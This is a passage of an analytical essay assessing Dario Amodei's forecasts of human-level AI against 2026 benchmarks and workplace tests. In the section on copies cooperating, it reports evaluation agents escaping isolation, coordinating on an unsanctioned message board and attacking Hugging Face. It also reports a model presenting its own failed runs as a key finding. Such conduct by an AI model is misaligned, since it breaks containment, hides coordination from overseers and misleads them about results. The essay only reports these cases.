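Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised a practical version of the problem when he appeared with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. A computer can check code or a proof, but someone may have to run an experiment to test whether a new chemical compound works or a prediction in physics is right. Even if models learn to do such work, they will get feedback more slowly.

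It is also unclear how Amodei could know that the remaining doubt is only 5%. Tasks that are hard to verify are hard to score, so they have no long, smooth record of improvement. The curves he extends come mostly from tasks that can be graded. He may well be right that the skills carry over to the others, but his evidence has to be what he sees the models do at Anthropic.

### Learning like a person

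Patel's main objection to Amodei came from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, though Patel warned that he might not be representing Sutton exactly. Sutton is an awkward critic for Amodei because his essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued for compute over clever techniques, much as Amodei's 2017 document did. Patel said a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel or navigate a web page. If developers have to teach these skills one by one, they may be scaling the wrong thing.

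Amodei accepted that there was a real puzzle in models training on trillions of words, far more than any person sees. He guessed that the difference didn't matter, because pretraining isn't equivalent to a person's education. A human brain starts with structure that evolution provided, whereas a model starts with random numbers, so training has to provide some of that structure too. He placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. He placed in-context learning, which is what a model picks up from the text in front of it while it works, between long-term and short-term human learning.

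Patel asked why companies were still building so many practice environments if models could learn on the fly. Amodei said the aim was to collect enough variety for the model to generalise, as had happened with GPT-2, and that nobody was trying to cover every skill. His answer is consistent with the rest of his view, but it also delays any test of that view, because a developer can always say that a missing skill will appear once the training is broad enough.

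They then argued about learning on the job. Patel employs video editors who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. He said that a language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but that he couldn't coach it to improve as he would a person. Amodei replied that a coding agent can read a whole codebase at once and take in what a new engineer might need six months to learn. He said that a million tokens of context is days or weeks of human reading. Patel pointed out that software is unusual because the code already records so much of what a worker needs to know. Few video editors have a written record of their employer's taste.

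Amodei answered that longer contexts would help and that achieving them was an engineering problem, although Patel noted that context lengths had grown little in the previous two years or so and that users reported worse results with very long ones. Amodei also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, within a year or two. He thought existing methods "may just be enough" without it, but said he didn't know for sure. Patel's objection remains stronger than Sutton's after this exchange. Customers have little reason to care how much data a model needed in training, but an assistant that can't improve with instruction lacks something employers pay for. Patel's objection also bears directly on Amodei's definition, which requires AI to work for weeks as a smart employee would.

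### Hassabis and LeCun

At Davos, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said they still fall short at learning from a few examples, learning continuously, remembering things for longer, and reasoning and planning. He thought closing these gaps might take one or two more breakthroughs. His standard is also higher than most, since it requires every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

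His dates are closer to Amodei's than "nowhere near" suggests. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, the same estimate as a year earlier, and in another talk that week he said five to ten years. Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would arrive in one to three years. Their timelines differ by a few years, and they disagree about whether the existing method needs an addition.

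Hassabis also considered thinking of a conjecture worth proving much harder than proving one. AI systems later proved several famous conjectures in 2026. This was a remarkable achievement, but people had posed those problems, so the proofs don't show that AI can come up with conjectures worth proving.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the approach altogether. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that trains models on video. Kahn reports him saying that language is easy compared with the physical world, which is why AI can pass the bar exam while nobody has a domestic robot. He thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of cause and effect that lets a system predict the results of its actions, and said he could not imagine building agents without one.

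The point about prediction applies to Amodei's definition, but the point about robots doesn't, because the definition covers only work that someone can do through a computer. Coding agents already work fairly well, which counts against LeCun's strongest wording, but programming is a forgiving test because an agent can run the program, see it fail and undo the change. Ordering the wrong chemicals or sending the wrong email is harder to reverse, so an agent doing that kind of work has more need to predict what will happen.

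Amodei had dismissed objections of this kind as early as November 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the world was "rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers" (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Many supposed limits have fallen, but that doesn't show that none remain. Continual learning, which Amodei himself is uncertain about, may be one.

### How Amodei arrives at a date

The four steps don't give a year. Amodei's sense of timing seems to come from two other sources. One is a comparison with people, in which models have progressed from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of professional work. The progression is easy to picture, but nobody has measured how far apart these levels are.

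The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. At Davos he said he had always imagined it happening this way, with models that are good at programming and AI research helping to produce the next generation and speeding up development. He acknowledged that AI can't accelerate some parts of the loop, such as making chips or waiting for a model to train. In February he estimated that coding models were making Anthropic 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. His short forecast therefore depends on progress accelerating, which is a stronger assumption than a trend continuing.

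Amodei told Patel that the chance of success within ten years was 90%, and later in the same conversation put it at 95% or 99%. He also gave a shorter timeline of one to two years, or "maybe more like one to three", which he described as a hunch and "more like a 50/50 thing". He defends only the ten-year forecast with arguments. The tsunami remark depends on the hunch, because "on the horizon" suggests something much closer than ten years away.

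### The record of his forecasts

Amodei told Kamath that extending simple curves almost lets you predict the future for free. His dated forecasts offer a way to check.

| Made | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | After an hour's conversation, "basically like a generally well educated human", possibly "in two or three years" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Met, in Patel's judgment |
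| March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | June to September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic reported over 90% for September 2026 |
| March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not met at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, as Fortune paraphrased it | January 2027 to January 2031 | Open |
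| January 2026 | AI doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs do end to end", perhaps "six to 12 months away" | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open, with a month left |
| March 2025, by Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |

"SWEs" are software engineers. Amodei's 2023 forecast was good. Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that he had been right, but that this felt unsatisfying because Patel had assumed such a system would automate large parts of office work. Amodei also deserves credit for warning in 2023 that AI might reach this threshold without seriously changing the economy. Still, the judgment that the forecast came true rests on an interviewer's impression, and "generally well educated" is an easy standard to meet.

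The forecast about code is easier to check, and it was wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined it seven months later in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* By then Amodei had told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it applied to many teams and not uniformly. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared projects. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts are included, but most people wouldn't have understood the forecast that way.

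Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic. Four months later, however, Rentier Digital's blog post *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* said his prediction had come true but put Claude's share of merged code at only 80%. In October, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If these figures measure the same thing, the company reached 90% between nine months and a year after his latest deadline. Greenblatt, a sceptic, had guessed that it would take 9 to 15 months from the original forecast, which would also have been slightly too early.

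All of this assumes a generous reading of the forecast, in which it applies only to Anthropic's code. Amodei had said "the code", which sounds like everyone's. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber revisited the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code by then, though he offered no measurement.

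### Writing code and replacing engineers

Amodei complains that people mistook a forecast about lines of code for one about jobs. He described a series of stages to Patel: AI writes 90% of the code, then all of it, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks, then all the tasks engineers do today. Even then, engineers might find new work managing the models. He expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but at a later stage.

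Amodei is right about the confusion, which has continued. Kahn reported him as saying at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, but according to the transcript, he said it "might" replace "most, maybe all" of that work. Kahn also left "entry-level" out of the jobs forecast, which makes it a much larger claim.

But the distinction weakens the code forecast as evidence for human-level AI. Patel pointed out that compilers, which turn programmers' instructions into ones a machine can run, already write all the machine code, and nobody thinks they replaced programmers. Greenblatt guessed that AI could write 90% of Anthropic's code while making its engineers less than twice as productive, partly because it encourages people to produce a lot of low-value code.

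Amodei's own numbers fit this. He told Kamath that a person becomes 20 times as productive when AI does 95% of a task. But the 20% speedup he estimated for Anthropic is what a company would get from removing about a sixth of its work. The two figures are compatible only if writing code is a fairly small part of building AI systems. The Davos forecast about an engineer's whole job is therefore a much better test of his view. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's engineers were increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work, so people still did a substantial part of the work.

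### Whether the date keeps receding

In October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". This was the earliest date he considered plausible, and he left room for much later ones. In March 2025, Anthropic cited the same essay in a submission to the White House but put the forecast more firmly, writing "we expect". By February 2026, Amodei remembered having said 2026, "maybe 2027", and called it a hunch that might be off by a year or two.

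| Said | Time remaining | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "as early as 2026" | 2026 or later |
| March 2025 | Two, three or "maybe four years" | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| January 2026 | "as little as 1–2 years" | January 2027 to January 2028, or considerably later |
| February 2026 | One to two years, maybe one to three | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| June 2026 | "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

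Amodei's earliest date has slipped from 2026 to the middle of 2027 in 20 months, which is uncomfortably close to a forecast that always stays a year or two away. But his latest date hasn't slipped, and his June range ends before the one he gave in March 2025. A delay of about a year is also within the error he allowed.

His confidence is harder to determine. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he was 70% or 80% sure of reaching Nobel-level AI within two to four years, which means by early 2029. Eleven months later he gave about even odds for a range that also ended in early 2029. He sounded more urgent by then, but the second estimate, taken literally, is less confident about the same date. This is weak evidence that his view had changed, because both estimates were spoken and he also told Patel that he had very high conviction about "a few years".

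In a second essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable before its deadline by working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to earlier milestones. AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and do virtually all their work by December. Engineers still direct and review Claude's code, which suggests that the December milestone is behind schedule.

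In late 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He made that estimate before pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026, so it shouldn't be read as a current forecast. He proposed counting the early-2027 prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, most remote office work or the remote part of scientific research.

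### Remembering the curves that worked

Amodei told Kamath that extrapolation had worked "over and over again". In 2023 he gave Patel a humbler account: he had been right about some things but "wrong about most things", and being right about 10% put someone well ahead of many people. Both accounts can be true. If someone makes 20 forecasts and two come true spectacularly, his stories about those two will be accurate, but listeners who hear only those stories will greatly overestimate how well his method works.

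Choosing which curve to extrapolate is also hard, because it's much easier to see afterwards which one mattered. Amodei reminded Kamath of Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists. Someone extending a curve of AI's skill at reading scans would have correctly predicted that the skill would improve, but would have been wrong to infer that radiologists would lose their jobs. Amodei's own guess about Anthropic's revenue erred in the opposite direction, because he expected the curve to flatten and it steepened. Much of the empirical knowledge that he says extrapolation requires is knowledge of which curve to trust, and that is hard to acquire.

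Interviewers also choose their guests after the results are known. When Amodei wrote his 2017 document, other researchers were betting on robots and video games, and some of them presumably had convincing curves too, but few people now ask them about their predictions. Dated forecasts are a fairer sample because forecasters commit to them before anyone knows the outcome. Three of the deadlines in the table of Amodei's forecasts have passed, and one of those three forecasts came true.

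## How close AI systems have come to Amodei's definition

Amodei's six-part definition of powerful AI is easier to check than his dates. In February 2026 he told Patel that no AI system met it yet. Ten months later, AI had helped settle mathematical problems that generations of experts had failed to solve. But the best public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, still couldn't do a research analyst's ordinary assignments to the standard an employer expects. At the time of the Kamath interview, Anthropic's newest model was Claude Opus 4.6.

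### Mathematics and physics

The first part of the definition requires AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and one of Amodei's examples is proving unproved theorems. In early 2026 the evidence for this was a handful of problems, some of them obscure, from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

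In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. It solves half of a Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote for the committee that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. Laureates also build on other people's work, so relying on it doesn't disqualify the result, but it makes the AI's own contribution harder to judge.

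Famous proofs don't show how often AI succeeds at mathematics, because nobody announces the conjectures it failed to prove. Benchmarks are a better measure because their problems are fixed in advance. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

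The same model did almost as well in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested it on 50 unpublished research calculations of a kind that typically takes a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found.

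A physicist who got 49 of these calculations right for the price of a coffee each would easily find work. But the calculations were well defined, and physicists spend much of their time deciding what to calculate. AI performance also differs between technical fields that look similar from outside. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's capability index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167.

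### Writing, biology and judgment

Amodei's definition also mentions extremely good novels, for which there is no accepted test. The closest evidence is people's accounts of giving models creative work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The model built a website covering 35 major works and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months.

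The first version was also joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick complained, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of the poems' rhythm and word choice without taking into account what Auden had said about them. Each fix took minutes, but Mollick had to point out the problems. He wonders whether some of them came from a difference in taste or from his not saying what he wanted. That is a fair doubt about one man's experiment, though a good human editor would probably have asked him what he wanted.

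METR, the evaluation organisation, tested models' judgment more formally in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result would be more informative with a human comparison, since most outsiders would presumably struggle to design an evaluation METR wanted.

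Biology is difficult to assess because a benchmark score can reflect both what a model knows and what its maker allows it to do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which biology is one of eleven fields. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, but Kan and colleagues think this is probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more of the tasks on safety grounds. The biology scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models compare with a Nobel laureate.

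### How long a model can work alone

The third part of the definition requires AI that can take a job lasting hours, days or weeks and do it without supervision. The best-known measure here is METR's time horizon. METR collects software tasks, times skilled people doing them, and runs each model about eight times on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. That curve can be written as:

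P = 1/(1 + (t/H)^s)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and s sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in far less than 12 hours.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for an employee. With s equal to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, 90% on 80-minute tasks, and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes.

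AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, puts Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, the record at the start of 2026. In January, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she wrote that this already looked much too conservative. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

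That interval runs from most of a working day to more than a working week because there are few long tasks to test models on. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. Once a model can do most of the tasks in the collection, its 50% point depends on a few hard ones whose length nobody has measured.

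Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. At those rates, horizons would grow from 12 hours in February to roughly 30 to 70 hours by December. That would match the "days" in Amodei's definition, but the projection extends the trend into the range where the measurements are weakest. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and its full title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

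Fithian (2026) found another problem with the scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This made some of the dramatic early growth in horizons easier to achieve. But the relationship was close to linear elsewhere, so this is no reason to dismiss the later gains.

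### Time horizons inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to tell success from failure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents in their own work, which is messier than a benchmark. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

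Based on these figures, OpenAI's 50% horizon is roughly two to four hours. Opus 4.6, a competitor's model from the beginning of the year, had a longer horizon on METR's tasks.

The gap is much wider if the agents have to succeed 80% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extending METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the companies' agents were 80% reliable only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam compares each company's model with an estimate for that same model, the gap shrinks to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

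Naam converted his benchmark figure from Epoch's capability index; METR did not measure it. The 80% threshold is also fragile, because if more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible as written, no model can reach it at any task length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks probably explain part of the gap, but the benchmark is still a poor forecast of useful work, because employees also receive badly written assignments and are expected to sort them out.

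### Doing the job as a good employee would

Epoch AI ran a more direct test using its own staff's work. In February, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, and it failed them all. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

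Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgment. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart with far too much information. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stop after their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better human work, which makes it risky to rely on them to check their own work.

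"None on any task" sounds worse than it is, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that AI masters, only the tasks it fails will remain. The share of requirements met also rose from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2 in about a month, which is a large gain if the two rounds were comparable. But Hong and colleagues caution that meeting 65% of the requirements may not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier ones.

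Scores are much lower on GDPx, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 tasks from specialists in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. The best score was 12% when the benchmark appeared on 1 November. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. These scores don't measure the share of the specialists' jobs that AI can do, because SemiAnalysis wanted tasks hard enough to leave room for future models, and the law and finance tasks get no partial credit by default. Safety refusals also lower the totals.

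None of these tests lasts for weeks. Mollick came closer when he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects were being planned. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan over a semester. He stopped before the model could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return. He suspected the business would need a few hours of human work a week, so the model is very useful but isn't yet the employee Amodei describes.

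### How much AI speeds up AI research

Amodei's short timeline depends on AI's ability to do AI research. In February, he estimated that coding models made Anthropic 15–20% faster overall. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

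In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and having Claude lead a piece of work doesn't necessarily save all the time people would have spent on it. If the 26% had taken people no time and nothing else had changed, the company would have become about 35% faster. A larger speedup would have to come from Claude's help with the rest of the work.

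METR tried to measure that kind of help in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each randomly assigned to use Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is a rare direct comparison between a model from around the time of the tsunami interview and one from later in the year. But it covers only one task, and a script's running time is the kind of result that is easy to check.

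Choosing experiments well is a more demanding part of research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is the strongest evidence that AI is acquiring something like research judgment. It is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that models design useless evaluations, possibly because *TasteVal* supplies a goal and the model only has to find an efficient way to reach it, whereas someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring.

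OpenAI's records fit that explanation. Its researchers gave agents more and more of the implementation and experiments between January and August, but still rarely gave them high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Company-wide results are harder to reconcile. Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the above-trend result of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according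 to The News International.

Both could be right, because progress can stay steady while AI does more of the work if each advance is harder to find than the last. But the measured rate, which was flat in October, is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

METR also assessed Anthropic from the inside. Newsroom America describes the resulting study as heavily redacted and reports its claim that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, which he calls irresponsible for a company that expects such a speedup soon. He has a point, because Amodei wants the public to believe that human-level AI is close, but his company's redactions hide the best measurements of how close it is.

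### Using computers, and running in millions of copies

The second part of the definition requires a model to use a computer more skilfully than the most capable people. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate software, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Astra is a clear improvement, but the most capable person at an office computer would probably score higher.

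There is much less evidence about the fourth part of the definition, controlling machines and laboratory equipment. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with coloured lights into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the joystick, and wrote six working games on its first try. Adapting to unfamiliar hardware is an achievement, but a mistake with a chemical reactor would do more harm than one with a keyboard.

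Models already meet the speed requirement for producing text. Amodei estimated in 2024 that a model could write a page in about twenty seconds. A person typing a 500-word page at 50 words a minute needs ten minutes, 30 times as long. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and that customers can pay double to make it 2.5 times faster. Finishing a job involves more than producing text, as Astra's 40 minutes per computer task shows, though Amodei's definition allows for slow software.

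The computing power used to train a model gives a rough estimate of how many copies of it could run at once. Processing a token during training takes about three times as much calculation as generating one afterwards. If a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same computers could then generate nearly 12 million tokens a second. That would support about 1.2 million copies writing at 10 tokens a second, around ten times the speed of a human typist, or 120,000 copies writing at 100. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, which would lower these numbers, while the compute spent on RL would raise them. On these assumptions, the company is already able to run "millions of copies", or close to being able to. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

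The sixth part of Amodei's definition, cooperation between copies, has already happened. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In another case, Fable 5.2 used separate critics and fact-checkers to review Mollick's Auden website. These examples show that copies can divide up work and build on one another's results, but not that a thousand copies produce better research than ten.

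### The same model at its best and worst

GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath and got 49 of 50 physics calculations right. In Epoch's October test, the same model ran a small pilot experiment on other AI systems. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the systems could do.

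Many trainee analysts would have caught this. The mathematics was trivial, and the hard part was suspecting that something had gone wrong. A contest problem includes everything needed to solve it, has no faults in its setup, and has a definite answer. An analyst has to work out which facts matter, and often the only sign of a mistake is a strange result. Training by trial and error suits contest problems better, because a computer can reward a correct proof but can't easily reward a justified doubt.

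Uneven abilities count against an AI model more than against a person because Amodei's definition requires one model to be excellent in most fields and to behave like a smart employee. Plenty of distinguished mathematicians would make terrible analysts, but nobody concludes that they lack human intelligence, and an employer can hire someone else for the analysis. Astra's ability to do frontier mathematics also doesn't imply that it can do easier things, an inference that works reasonably well for people.

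*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no good scale for averaging a model's abilities and comparing the result with a person's. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but five points on one benchmark may not represent as much improvement as five points on another, or as five points elsewhere on the same one. The average score on a test of proofs and cluttered charts depends mostly on how many of each the tester includes.

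Whether AI is "human-level" depends on what someone wants to know. To replace an analyst, AI must be good enough at every skill the job requires, because one undetected error can spoil the report. But AI may be dangerous even if it is strong in only a few skills. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, and the swarm could do this without being good at unrelated skills such as graphic design. His tsunami claim, which he applies to both risks and jobs, is therefore more plausible as a warning about some of the risks than as a statement about jobs.

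Mollick's standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there, which is reasonable by his definition, but that definition is much easier to meet than Amodei's.

### Whether benchmarks measure intelligence at all

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a 2026 *Nature* essay that AI already has human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible, reliable competence in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and that test scores are poor evidence of it. Tests isolate narrow skills, and developers train models on the tests or on material that closely resembles them.

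The same behaviour can come from very different processes. Researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort new ones, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a study of news sources, language models often reached the same verdicts as human judges using different criteria, and stayed confident when there was little evidence and the humans withheld judgment.

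Their warning about tests has held up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in interactive environments. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models on OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. The team behind the test called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that saturating the test does not prove general intelligence. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said when the model appeared that AGI was here. A few weeks later, Astra was failing Epoch's assignments. It also misread its own failed runs, which closely resembles the unjustified confidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe.

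Their account of what AI cannot do has held up less well. They discounted the Erdős proofs because the models had searched and recombined existing techniques, and because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity. Perhaps AI also recombined existing techniques to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but that problem was famous and had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years. If recombining techniques can settle such a problem, it's a much smaller limitation than it sounded. They also wrote that language models lack persistent goals and struggle with long tasks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together persistently towards a goal that nobody had given them.

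Amodei's definition concerns what a system can do, so the argument about inner processes doesn't count against him. If a model ran a laboratory for a month and cured a disease, the cure would help patients whether or not the model had reasoned as a biologist does. The process still matters, because a system that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons is likely to fail when conditions change. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research in which models stayed accurate even with key information missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Finding out whether a newer model has this weakness requires testing it on unfamiliar work, as Epoch and Mollick did, with mixed results.

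Refuting Chen and Belkin also would not refute Amodei's main claim that powerful AI was close, because evidence that it has not yet arrived does not establish when it will.

### Which parts current systems meet

| Part of the definition | Best evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields | Riemann hypothesis; 49 of 50 physics calculations; weak results on judgment and taste | Met in parts of mathematics and physics, unmet across most fields |
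| Uses a computer better than the most capable people | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Partly met |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks like a smart employee | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI; no task at Epoch's employee standard | Partly met for hours, unmet for weeks |
| Controls machines and laboratory equipment | Mollick's keyboard | Partly met, with little testing |
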